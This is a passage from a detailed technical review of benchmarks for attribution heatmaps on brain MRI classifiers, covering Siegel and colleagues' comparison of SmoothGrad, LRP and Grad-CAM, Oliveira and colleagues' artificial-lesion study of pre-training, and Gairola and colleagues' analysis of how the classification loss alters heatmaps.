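Suppose there is one component, the average hippocampus measures 4.0 cm³, and each unit of the component adds 0.3 cm³. A person with a component score of 2 has an expected volume of 4.6 cm³. If the actual volume is 4.5 cm³, the target is −0.1. Another person with the same hippocampal volume but a component score of 0 has a target of +0.5.

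The team mapped which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) correlated with the target and removed components until, judging by eye, they saw the correlations concentrated in the intended region. They removed 15 components for the brain stem and 425 for the gyrus rectus, a strip of cortex above the eyes. With at most 444 measurements available, removing 425 components takes out nearly everything the rest of the cortex can linearly predict, far more than overall brain size.

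To check the result, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. The table shows six of the ten targets. The first two columns give the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target mask.

| Corrected target | Voxels in mask, before correction | Voxels in mask, after correction | R², whole scan | R², region removed |
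|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Prediction collapsed for every target except the brain stem. The width of the removed area is uncertain because the companion manuscript describing the correction gives the margin around the region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. With a 20 mm margin, the test would provide little information about tissue next to the target.

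### Artificial diseases, lesions and brain age

The corrected measurements are continuous values, so predicting them is a regression task. Three other kinds of task make the benchmark more realistic, and only one is classification.

| Task | Type | Reference for the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected regional measurements | Regression | Mask of one region |
| Artificial diseases | Classification | Masks of two regions |
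| Lesion load | Regression | Each person's own lesion mask |
| Brain age | Regression | List of regions known to change with age |

An artificial disease is a label that depends on two corrected measurements. For the first disease, people counted as patients if their gyrus rectus area was above the 60th percentile and their caudate volume was at or below the 40th. The second disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The team excluded anyone who fell between the two percentiles on either measurement, which left about 29,000 people for each disease, a quarter of them patients.

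The networks reached accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80, only modestly above the 0.75 or so that calling everyone healthy would score. Even so, these accuracies show that the networks used information about both the gyrus rectus and the caudate, because knowing either measurement alone barely improves on calling everyone healthy. Among people with a large gyrus rectus, for example, only about half have the disease.

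For the lesion task, a network predicted the volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots associated with stroke and dementia, with an R² of 0.93. An automatic program outlined the lesions in each scan, so each patient had their own mask. This ground truth is weaker than the one for the corrected measurements because the team did not remove the influence of the rest of the brain from the target. Lesions become more common with age, so a network could partly infer their volume from other signs of ageing. The target also covers only lesions near the ventricles, so highlighting any other lesions in the masks would count as correct even though they did not contribute to the label.

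For the brain-age task, which has no mask, Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 regions by attribution and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to ageing. A random ranking would get about 17% of them right. This tests only plausibility, because a network may rely on signs of age that the meta-analysis did not cover, or use only a few of those it did.

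### SmoothGrad compared with LRP and Grad-CAM

The main experiments used a three-dimensional version of ResNet-50. Before scoring the heatmaps, Siegel and colleagues took absolute values, smoothed them and set everything below the 99th percentile to zero, so relevance mass accuracy covers only the top-scoring 1% of voxels. SmoothGrad significantly outperformed every version of LRP and Grad-CAM on this measure, averaged over the tasks. Input×Gradient also performed well.

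Two other measures work at the level of regions. The true-positive rate is the share of scans in which the target region ranks among the top three. The false-positive rate is the share in which attribution more than 2 cm from the target exceeds the 99th percentile of attribution within 2 cm of it. A single spot of high attribution outside that distance may be enough to make a scan a false positive, so rates near zero are hard to achieve.

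The table shows both measures for the eight targets other than the ventricle and the brain stem. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, and the LRP column gives the lowest and highest rates among four versions of LRP.

| Corrected target | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.45 |
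| Putamen, brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.22 |

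Grad-CAM found four of the eight targets in most scans and missed the other four almost entirely, although Siegel and colleagues describe its failure as consistent. It located the pallidum 71% of the time but never the putamen next to it. This unevenness is arguably worse for users than a uniformly poor result, because they can't know in advance whether their target is one that Grad-CAM tends to find.

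When the team repeated the main analysis with a three-dimensional DenseNet-121 instead of ResNet-50, SmoothGrad again did well, while LRP and Grad-CAM again did not. A poor implementation probably doesn't explain LRP's results, because the team used software by researchers close to the original LRP group and discussed the implementation with two of the method's developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek.

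### Whether attribution outside the region is an error

In the masking experiment, networks could not predict the residual without the target region, which shows that the region is necessary. But a network given the whole scan might still use other regions as well, so the experiment does not support the claim by Siegel and colleagues that any attribution outside the target region can be confidently interpreted as a failure of the explanation method.

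The correction makes regions outside the hippocampus useful for predicting the target. In the earlier example, two people with identical hippocampi had targets of −0.1 and +0.5, so only the rest of the brain distinguishes them. A good network would estimate the expected hippocampal volume from other regions and subtract it from the actual volume. Those regions would be suppressor variables, like the second pixel in the two-pixel example.

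It is possible to work out how much a network could achieve without them. If the components explain a share $s$ of the variation in the raw volume, the squared correlation between the raw volume and the residual is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)} = 1 - s$$

A linear prediction from the raw volume alone therefore can't exceed an R² of $1-s$. The network for the caudate reached 0.88, so the raw volume could have been enough only if the components explained at most 12% of its variation. That seems low for a measurement that correlated with voxels all over the brain before the correction. However, the team had aligned every scan to a standard brain, which can also rescale the scan. If it did, the caudate's size in the image was already partly relative to brain size, and the network needed less information from elsewhere.

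A supplement to the paper acknowledges that predicting the corrected measurements requires interpretation relative to suppressor variables, which are a plausible source of attribution outside the mask. Siegel and colleagues respond that suppressors are a technical detail of the model's behaviour, and that explanations in biomedicine should prioritise regions directly related to the target. Stefan Haufe, a co-author, has argued for a similar standard in his work on suppressors. But this standard bases ground truth on the data, so an explanation that fails it may still be faithful to the network.

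The false-positive finding is therefore weaker as evidence that LRP misrepresents the network. LRP often highlighted the ventricles, which grow as the brain shrinks, so a network might well have used them to estimate how much shrinkage to expect. But several results make it unlikely that suppressors explain all the false positives:

- SmoothGrad and Input×Gradient also give attribution to suppressors, and they did well on the same networks. If the networks had depended on distant voxels more strongly than on the target, SmoothGrad should have shown this. It could still have missed a weak dependence spread over many voxels, especially after the cut-off at the 99th percentile.
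- The gyrus rectus needed the most components, so one might expect its network to make the most use of other regions. LRP had its lowest false-positive rates on this target.
- LRP's highest rates were on the two thickness targets, where 40% or more of the correlated voxels still lay outside the mask after the correction. Part of the problem there may be an imperfect ground truth. For the caudate, however, 99% of the correlated voxels lay inside the mask, and LRP still had false positives in 29% to 59% of scans.

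The opposite masking experiment, training networks on the target region alone, would be more informative. If they did as well as networks trained on whole scans, the rest of the brain would be unnecessary for the prediction. A network trained on whole scans might still use other regions, however. Testing this would require altering a distant region, such as the ventricles, and measuring how much that network's output changed.

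### Reversed rankings on photographs

Siegel and colleagues suspected that LRP and Grad-CAM failed because their developers had designed and tuned them for photographs. They ran the same methods on a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared the heatmaps with 7,769 object outlines, excluding objects that filled more than half of the picture. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM achieving high relevance mass accuracy and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly. The order differed again on CLEVR-XAI, where LRP came first, SmoothGrad was in the middle and Grad-CAM came last.

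The reversal is good evidence that a ranking established on photographs does not hold for brain scans. It is weaker evidence of the reason, because the two experiments differed in much more than the type of image. The ground truth for the photographs consists of annotated object outlines, so a method can score well just by highlighting whole objects. The photograph task was also classification, while most of the brain tasks were regression.

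The team also processed the heatmaps differently, taking absolute values for brain scans but summing the three colour channels and discarding negative scores for photographs. Discarding negative scores makes sense for LRP, where they represent evidence against the class. For SmoothGrad, the sign may depend only on whether an object is darker or lighter than its background, so this step removes pixels that may matter a great deal, which could explain some of SmoothGrad's poor result.

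### Proposed causes and what the team tested

For Grad-CAM, Siegel and colleagues propose two causes. The last convolutional layer may be too coarse for small brain structures. That layer also represents complex objects, such as a dog made up of edges and body parts, whereas a lesion is little more than a group of unusually bright voxels.

They tested the first idea, that low resolution explains the failure, by computing Grad-CAM at earlier layers, which have finer maps. One stage earlier, the true-positive rate rose from 0.06 to 0.65 for the hippocampus but fell from 0.84 to 0.08 for the caudate. At the earliest stage, the rate did not exceed 0.05 for any target. The team conclude that resolution does not explain the failure. But Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, which is less appropriate in early layers because the effect of a feature there can vary by position. The finer maps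 may therefore have helped, while the averaging did more harm.

For LRP, they suggest three mechanisms:

- **Contrast:** The usual rules may pull attribution towards sharp boundaries, such as the edge between fluid and tissue around the ventricles.
- **Discarded negative contributions:** Some rules ignore or reduce negative contributions within the network. This may help to outline an object in a photograph but distort the explanation of a regression.
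- **Extreme values:** Unusually bright or dark voxels may receive too much attribution because LRP multiplies weights by input values.

A network that subtracts an expected volume from a measured one shows the second mechanism clearly, since both volumes determine the answer. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), positive relevance in a regression pushes the prediction up and negative relevance pushes it down. The paper recommends that researchers justify the rule they choose for each layer. Some rules may also wrongly assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

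Siegel and colleagues did not test the three mechanisms separately, which they say would require systematic experiments. Input×Gradient, which is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, did well, so the problem probably lies in the more elaborate rules rather than in passing relevance backwards. Two of the four LRP versions used a "flat" rule in the first layer, which ignores the voxels' values. They had lower false-positive rates than their counterparts without it on all eight targets. For the caudate, for instance, the rate fell from 0.53 to 0.29 in one pair and from 0.59 to 0.38 in the other. This is as expected if the third mechanism contributes, although the flat rule also blurs the heatmap slightly, and the remaining false positives need another explanation.

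Because the artificial diseases are classification tasks, they partly test whether regression explains the ranking of the methods. Siegel and colleagues report that SmoothGrad remained the more reliable method across all the stages, so regression alone probably does not explain it.

They recommend SmoothGrad over Input×Gradient mainly because Input×Gradient measures contributions relative to an input of zero, which they say represents non-brain tissue. But with the values in the companion manuscript, normalization subtracts 232.55 from each voxel and divides by 414.41, so the background becomes −0.56 and zero represents a raw brightness of 232.55. Zero is still an arbitrary reference point, so the recommendation is reasonable even though the stated reason is inexact.

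### Brain-scan heatmaps in other studies

Samek, one of LRP's developers, had co-authored *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022), which applied LRP to brain-age networks trained on 2,637 people. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* also used LRP on two brain-age CNNs and found that the lateral ventricles had the highest relevance in every dataset. The networks may have relied on the ventricles, which enlarge with age. But LRP also highlighted the ventricles in networks trained to predict measurements of other regions, so the heatmaps alone can't show whether the brain-age networks relied on them.

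*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) still used Grad-CAM. It found diffuse heatmaps for its two weakest pre-trained networks and a bright spot at the edge of the image for another, which it interpreted as a possible shortcut. It acknowledges that the heatmaps can't establish causality. Diffuse heatmaps are especially hard to interpret, since Grad-CAM also produced them for networks that had to use a small, known region to make their predictions.

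Other results suggest that Grad-CAM's performance depends heavily on the network. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared heatmaps with expert outlines of tumours, which covered 1.6% of the image on average. Grad-CAM and its variants placed between 0.25 and 6.2 times the chance share of attribution inside the tumour, while Integrated Gradients and LIME placed 1.4 to 3.0 times that share. Even the best Grad-CAM result put only about 10% of the attribution on the tumour.

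*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate heatmaps without constructing targets. It applied seven measures of explanation quality to eight attribution methods, using scans from UK Biobank and an Alzheimer's study. Only one measure, the stability of heatmaps across networks retrained from different random weights, did consistently well. It agreed with known anatomical differences and with radiologists' judgments, both of which are tests of plausibility. But a stable heatmap can still be wrong. If LRP's rules draw attribution to the ventricles in every retrained network, the heatmaps will be stable whether or not the networks use the ventricles.

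## Artificial brain lesions and the effect of pre-training

Siegel and colleagues left their brain scans unaltered, so they had to construct a target that depended on one region. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) instead drew artificial lesions on MRI scans of healthy brains and trained CNNs to classify the lesions by shape. Nothing else in the scans predicts the class, so the lesion pixels form a data-based mask.

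The team, which shares members with the XAI-TRIS team, used the dataset to study how pre-training affects heatmaps. Labelled medical scans are scarce, so developers often fine-tune a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Some researchers doubt that this suits medicine, because photographs and scans contain very different structures. Oliveira and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with one pre-trained on brain scans, fine-tuning each to five different degrees.

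### Growing lesions from noise

The scans come from the Human Connectome Project and show about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Oliveira and colleagues took horizontal slices, kept those with less than 55% black pixels, and padded and cropped them to 270×270 pixels.

To make the lesions, the team blurred 256×256 images of random noise into soft light and dark patches. Otsu's method, the automatic cut-off used in CheXlocalize, turned these into white shapes on a black background. Erosion then stripped pixels from the edges of each shape, and opening removed specks and thin bridges. A second erosion made some shapes more irregular. Each connected white region that remained was a candidate lesion.

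The team sorted the candidates by compactness. A shape with perimeter $p$ can have an area $A$ of at most $p^2/4\pi$, and only a circle reaches this limit. Compactness is the fraction of the limit that the shape reaches:

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Regular lesions needed a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones a compactness below 0.4, and the dataset contains none in between. For comparison, a circle has a compactness of 1 and a strip six times as long as it is wide has 0.38. A square has 0.79, just too low to count as regular. Finally, the team blurred the edges of the lesions slightly.

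In the supplement to their preprint, *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2023) illustrate the process with candidates of 49 pixels. If they kept this size constant throughout, a network cannot infer the class from a lesion's size or total brightness and has to use its shape.

### Placing lesions in a scan

Each slice contains three to five lesions of the same kind, at random positions in the brain and without overlap. Half of the slices have regular lesions and half have irregular ones. Drawing the same lesions on a black image gives the mask. (The published formula for the mask is misprinted. It accepts any pixel whose value differs from 0 or from 1, which is true of every pixel.)

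The parameter $w$ sets the maximum intensity of the lesions. A higher $w$ makes them whiter, which makes both classification and explanation easier. Oliveira and colleagues used $w = 0.5$ throughout and limited the brain to values between 0 and 0.7. They say they combined the lesions and the brain by multiplying them pixel by pixel, but multiplying by values of at most 0.5 would darken the scan, so their software must do something more.

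The brain behind a lesion can make the lesion harder to recognize. Suppose a lesion brightens the tissue beneath it by half. Tissue with a value of 0.4 rises to 0.6, which is also the value of some healthy tissue. A network can't tell the two apart from a single pixel. But if the pixels just outside the bright area have values near 0.4, the brighter pixel probably belongs to a lesion.

The outside pixels would then act as suppressor variables. Oliveira and colleagues note that their design may produce suppressors, and later write that networks partly use background features. They report no experiment that measures how much their own networks used them.

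### Two pre-trained networks and five degrees of fine-tuning

All the networks are versions of VGG-16. One starting point was the standard network pre-trained on ImageNet. The other was a network that the team trained to tell male from female brains, using 24,924 lesion-free slices from 60% of the participants. The slices for the lesion task came from other people, so the second network was not tested on brains used in its pre-training.

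The ImageNet network was pre-trained on over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, whereas the brain network was pre-trained on far fewer images in only two classes. Any difference between the two networks' heatmaps could therefore come from the kind of image, the amount of data or the pre-training task.

VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a max-pooling layer. The team fine-tuned the network up to the first max-pooling layer ("1conv"), up to the second ("2conv"), and so on to the whole network ("all"), keeping the other layers frozen. Taken literally, this means they retrained the layers nearest the image first, whereas the common practice is to retrain the last layers and keep the early ones.

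Oliveira and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the popular view that the first layers of a CNN capture low-level information shared by different kinds of images. But if 1conv retrains the first block, the frozen ImageNet layers are the later ones, and poor heatmaps at 1conv suggest that the problem lies in those. Their argument would be stronger if they had fine-tuned from the output backwards.

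According to the preprint, the team fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 slices and tested the heatmaps on another 2,500 from the same group of participants, so the same brain may appear in both sets. Any overlap wouldn't reveal the class, because the lesions are random, but a network might more easily discount a brain it was trained on.

### Attribution methods and baselines

Oliveira and colleagues used attribution methods from the Captum software library. The methods section lists seven: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. The results mention eight, and the study's public code, braindatalab's *Pretrain_XAI_gt*, includes the eighth, Input×Gradient. The study doesn't include Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, so it can't be compared directly with the brain-scan results for those two methods.

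The team kept the library's default settings and used a black image wherever a method needed a baseline. They did not tune the methods on the masks, so their scores are closer to what an ordinary user would get than the best-case scores for CLEVR-XAI are.

Their measure, "explanation performance", is relevance rank accuracy computed on absolute scores. The chance level is very low because five lesions of 49 pixels each cover about 0.3% of a slice, or somewhat more with their blurred edges.

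Chance is too easy a comparison, so the team added three baselines: the Laplace and Sobel edge filters, and a VGG-16 with random weights, which classifies the slices with 50% accuracy. Unlike with the edge filters, the team applied the same attribution methods to this untrained network as to the trained ones. If a method tends to highlight bright pixels whatever the network has learned, its results on the untrained network should show this.

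### Results for the most accurate networks

For each degree of fine-tuning, the team trained 15 networks with different random seeds and selected those with the highest test accuracy. Except at 1conv, all the selected networks exceeded 90% accuracy. The ImageNet networks improved with more fine-tuning and came close to 100%, while the brain networks peaked at 3conv.

Oliveira and colleagues write that ImageNet pre-training consistently gave higher accuracy, but at 1conv the average accuracies in the preprint are 74.9% for the ImageNet networks and 80.6% for the brain networks.

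Better classification did not always bring better heatmaps. The team presents the scores as box plots, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size:

- At 1conv and 2conv, the heatmaps from ImageNet networks were worse for every attribution method.
- For deconvolution, and to some extent for guided backpropagation, ImageNet pre-training led to considerably worse heatmaps.
- More fine-tuning generally improved the heatmaps, although for some combinations of method and pre-training the improvement stopped or slightly reversed at 4conv.

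In one example slice, deconvolution on the networks pre-trained on ImageNet produced a regular grid that roughly filled the outline of the brain. On the networks pre-trained on brain scans, it concentrated more on the lesions once enough layers had been fine-tuned. Guided backpropagation also highlighted less of the surrounding anatomy on these networks.

Deconvolution's poor result is at least partly due to the method itself. Other methods located the lesions much better on the same ImageNet networks, so the networks' use of the background can't explain the whole difference. The results at 1conv and 2conv are harder to interpret because all the methods did worse on ImageNet networks, which could mean that these networks used the lesions less.

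The heatmap scores cover 2,371 test slices that, according to the preprint, all the networks classified correctly. But the preprint gives a test set of 2,500 slices, and a network with 74.9% accuracy would classify only about 1,870 of those correctly. Either the selection ignored the 1conv networks or the test set was larger than stated.

### Why accuracy has to match

Classification accuracy is a possible confounder when comparing heatmaps from networks with different pre-training. A network that classifies poorly may not have learned to use the lesions properly. A faithful heatmap for it should then put less attribution on the lesions, and will score lower than a heatmap for an accurate network. If one kind of pre-training produces more accurate networks, it may therefore appear to improve the heatmaps even when the attribution methods work equally well with either kind.

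The preprint reports correlations above 0.9 between accuracy and heatmap score for almost every combination of pre-training and attribution method. Each correlation appears to use only five points, one average per degree of fine-tuning, and the 1conv networks lie far below the rest. A single outlier can produce a high correlation. For example, accuracies of 0.75, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 with heatmap scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.38 have a correlation of 0.97, which falls to 0.29 without the first pair. The published correlations are good evidence that inaccurate networks have bad heatmaps, but weaker evidence about differences among accurate networks.

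To control for accuracy, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that all had close to 90% accuracy. The table lists the networks' average accuracies and their learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

| Degree of fine-tuning | ImageNet, accuracy | Brain scans, accuracy | ImageNet, learning rate | Brain scans, learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1conv | 74.9% | 80.6% | 0.020 | 0.038 |
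| 2conv | 88.7% | 89.8% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 3conv | 89.4% | 87.8% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4conv | 88.8% | 88.1% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| All | 89.3% | 89.4% | 0.004 | 0.010 |

In this comparison, pre-training on brain scans gave better heatmaps than pre-training on ImageNet for every attribution method. The accuracies don't match at 1conv, where no network came near 90% and the networks pre-trained on brain scans were almost six percentage points more accurate. The evidence is strongest at 3conv and 4conv, where the ImageNet networks were slightly more accurate, so accuracy can't explain why their heatmaps were worse.

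But matching the accuracies introduced another difference. The ImageNet networks could reach nearly 100% accuracy, so those at 89% had stopped well short of what they could learn. The brain networks had lower peak accuracy in all but the 1conv condition, so 89% was closer to their limit. Their learning rates were also roughly two to four times as high at every degree of fine-tuning, which may have moved the networks further from their pre-trained weights. The comparison may therefore be partly between brain networks that had adapted to the lesion task and ImageNet networks that had only begun to adapt.

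This could also explain another of the study's findings. The ImageNet networks' heatmaps were much worse at 89% accuracy than at nearly 100%, whereas the brain networks' heatmaps hardly changed. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that pre-training on similar images keeps heatmaps stable over a wider range of accuracy. That may be true, but the ImageNet networks also had a larger drop in accuracy.

The matched comparison helps show how pre-training affects heatmaps, but it is less useful for choosing a network, because a developer would normally use the most accurate network available and would not hold an ImageNet network back to 89%. Among the most accurate networks, ImageNet pre-training was most clearly a disadvantage with deconvolution and when most layers stayed frozen. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network and uses an attribution method other than deconvolution has less reason to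 avoid ImageNet pre-training.

### Three networks per condition

The published paper is inconsistent about how many networks were used for each degree of fine-tuning. According to its description of the experiments, the team selected the three best of the 15 for each degree, but the results and captions refer to five. The correct number is almost certainly three. The preprint's accuracy table lists three networks per condition and averages over those three, and the description of the code from braindatalab also gives three. "Five" may be a confusion with the five degrees of fine-tuning.

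Three networks give little evidence of how much the results would change with new random seeds. The box plots show variation between 2,371 images, not between networks, so a difference that appears in thousands of images may still depend on the few networks tested.

All the ImageNet versions began with the same pre-trained weights, and all the brain versions began with the same sex classifier, so the 15 seeds varied only the fine-tuning. A second sex classifier, or a network pre-trained to estimate age from the same scans, might have given different heatmaps.

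The study also did not include a VGG-16 trained from random weights on the lesions. It can therefore compare two kinds of pre-training but can't show whether either makes heatmaps better or worse than no pre-training.

### What a low score means

The lesions are the only source of class information, so a network with 89% accuracy must use them. As in CLEVR-XAI, the network may also use other parts of the image, so attribution on the surrounding brain may be an error or may correctly show a suppressor.

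Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet heatmaps are weaker because the networks may still contain representations of cats, dogs and other objects, which interfere when a method passes activations back through the layers. A faithful heatmap should reflect these leftover representations only if they affect the output. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, so it remains unclear whether the heatmaps are wrong.

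A network may also need only part of the mask. All the lesions in a slice are of the same kind, so one clearly visible lesion is enough to identify the class. Suppose a slice has four lesions of 50 pixels each and the network relies on only one of them. A faithful heatmap would put all its attribution on that lesion. Its relevance mass accuracy would be 1, but its relevance rank accuracy would be only about 0.25, because the other 150 of the 200 top-ranked pixels would be drawn from the rest of the image, where attribution is zero.

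Oliveira and colleagues found that the heatmaps generally did not highlight all the lesions, even when they highlighted most of them. They treat this as a shortcoming, and it is one for someone who wants to find every lesion, but an incomplete heatmap may still describe the network correctly.

The choice of task causes another difficulty. To tell a round lesion from an elongated one, a network has to detect where the lesion ends, so the dark pixels just outside its edge matter as well as the bright ones inside. The lesion masks extend no further than the blurred edges, so a network that compares both sides of an edge will use some pixels outside the mask. Pixels in the middle of a large lesion may provide little information about its shape but still count as part of the correct answer.

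Researchers could test these explanations by removing lesions from a slice one at a time, to see whether the network needs all of them, and by putting the same lesions on a different brain, to see how much the background affects the output. The edited images would still be of a familiar kind as long as at least three lesions remained.

### Differences between individual images

For every attribution method, scores varied widely between images. Even highly accurate networks produced heatmaps that ranged from very good to very poor. Oliveira and colleagues consider this a serious problem for medical use, because a doctor looks at one patient's heatmap, and a good average score is little assurance that this heatmap is reliable.

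The measure itself may cause some of the variation. If a network relies on a single lesion, a faithful heatmap would score about 0.33 on a slice with three equal lesions and 0.20 on a slice with five. How visible a lesion is also depends on the tissue behind it. But these effects can't explain every method's poor scores, because scores differed greatly even between methods applied to the same network.

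The variation would probably be larger in practice, because the team scored only slices that the networks had classified correctly, which are likely to be the easier ones. A doctor would also see heatmaps for wrong predictions, without knowing which predictions were wrong.

### Bright lesions and inflated scores

A lesion's brightness can help an attribution method even when the network is untrained. According to the preprint, six of the eight methods gave the lesions more attribution than the rest of the brain in a network with random weights. These six also gave extra attribution to some of the lighter regions of the brain itself. The other two, gradient saliency and deconvolution, spread their attribution more evenly.

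Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and similar methods multiply by the pixel value, which is an obvious cause because it favors bright pixels. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but it tends to trace edges, and the lesions have clear ones.

In a later study of watermarks, Clark and colleagues concluded that visually salient structures attract attribution largely regardless of training. They extended the concern to artificial lesions, warning that structures that stand out in medical images may raise the scores of attribution methods, and called for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into their surroundings. Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe, from the group that created the lesion dataset, co-wrote the study.

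The warning applies mainly to the absolute scores. A rank accuracy of 0.5 on bright lesions is less impressive if the same method gets 0.3 from a network that has learned nothing. The comparison between ImageNet and brain pre-training is less affected, because both groups of networks were given the same lesions. Brightness alone can't explain why one group had better heatmaps, although it may have hidden part of the difference by raising both groups' scores.

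Lowering $w$ would make the lesions less conspicuous, but it would also make the classification harder and probably reduce accuracy, which would bring back the confounder. Darkening some lesions and brightening others, independently of their shape, would be a better test. A method that merely highlights bright pixels would miss the dark lesions, even if the network used both kinds equally.

### Realism and the choice of network

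The lesions loosely imitate white matter hyperintensities, the bright spots that Siegel and colleagues used in their lesion task. Real hyperintensities are bright on T2-weighted scans, but on the T1-weighted scans used here, they usually look dark or barely stand out. The artificial lesions also appear at random positions throughout the brain, whereas real ones occur in white matter and are especially common near the ventricles.

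Oliveira and colleagues had networks classify lesions as round or elongated, which gives every image a mask. They rejected the more natural task of telling healthy brains from brains with lesions because they could not define a mask for "healthy". If a network calls a brain healthy because it finds no lesions, the evidence is spread over the whole brain. The team acknowledges that the shape distinction has no direct medical meaning.

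Earlier reviewers of the study suggested using real lesions annotated by experts. The team replied that experts may overlook a feature that a network has correctly learned to use, or mark one that is irrelevant. The team cited the dispute over whether beta-amyloid and tau proteins cause dementia as an example of how medical knowledge changes. They consider annotated scans a useful addition to images in which the informative pixels are known, but not a replacement for them.

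Reviewers also objected to the use of a single architecture, VGG-16. Oliveira and colleagues responded that they mainly aimed to provide a dataset for testing attribution methods, not to survey different networks. This is a reasonable defence of the dataset, but the advantage of pre-training on brain scans was still shown only for one architecture and one pair of pre-trained networks. Newer CNNs such as ResNet-50 have connections that let information skip layers, so freezing part of the network may affect them differently. The result would need repeating on other networks before developers could rely on it.

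## How the classification layer on a pre-trained network changes its heatmaps

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's features and its classification layer together, so a comparison like the one with artificial lesions can't show which of the two altered the heatmaps. Gairola and colleagues isolated the classification layer's effect by freezing pre-trained backbones and training only new classification layers. They found that changing the loss used to train this layer could nearly double a localization score. This is partly because, with softmax, two classification layers can make identical predictions and still produce very different heatmaps.

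### Backbones, layers and scores

The CNN in the comparison is ResNet-50, pre-trained in five ways. One network was trained on labelled photographs. Three were trained by self-supervision, which needs no labels because it compares altered copies of the same image, such as two crops. MoCov2 trains a network to give two copies of one image similar features and to keep them distinct from the features of other images. BYOL does not use the other images for comparison, and trains the network to predict, from one copy, the features that a slowly updated version of itself computes from the other. DINO also uses a slowly updated version, but matches probability-like outputs. The fifth network comes from CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions.

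Gairola and colleagues trained new layers on these frozen backbones with either softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They scored the heatmaps with the grid pointing game on 3×3 grids, where chance is 11.1%, and with the energy pointing game on object boxes.

### Two layers with identical predictions

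Suppose the classification layer is linear and works on feature maps averaged over the image. If $\bar{A}^k$ is the average of feature map $A^k$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the logit is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar{A}^k$$

Now add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Each logit changes by the same amount, $s = \sum_k v_k \bar{A}^k$, and the softmax probabilities stay as they were:

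$$\frac{e^{S_c+s}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+s}} = \frac{e^{s}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{s}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Softmax cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it doesn't change either. But the heatmap does. With $Z$ positions in each feature map, the contribution of position $(i,j)$ to the logit becomes

$$M'_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck}A^k_{ij} + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

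The second term is a heatmap of its own, and it is the same for every class.

If the duck's cell in a grid of nine photographs contributes 8 units to the duck logit and the other cells contribute nothing, the grid score is 100%. If a term common to all classes adds 10 units to every cell, the score falls to 18/98, or 18%. If it adds 100 units, the score is 108/908, or 12%, barely above chance. In both cases, the network gives every class the same probability as before. In an example from Gairola and colleagues, the heatmap scored 65.7% with one classification layer and 11.9% with an equivalent one.

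In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the classifier unchanged but can alter each logit's gradient arbitrarily. They concluded that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. They also asked why gradient heatmaps from ordinary networks still look sensible, since nothing in the loss requires it.

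### Why binary cross-entropy fixes the shift

Binary cross-entropy passes each logit through its own sigmoid function, $\sigma(S) = 1/(1+e^{-S})$, and penalizes every class separately. For an image of class $y$,

$$L = -\log \sigma(S_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} \log\big(1-\sigma(S_c)\big)$$

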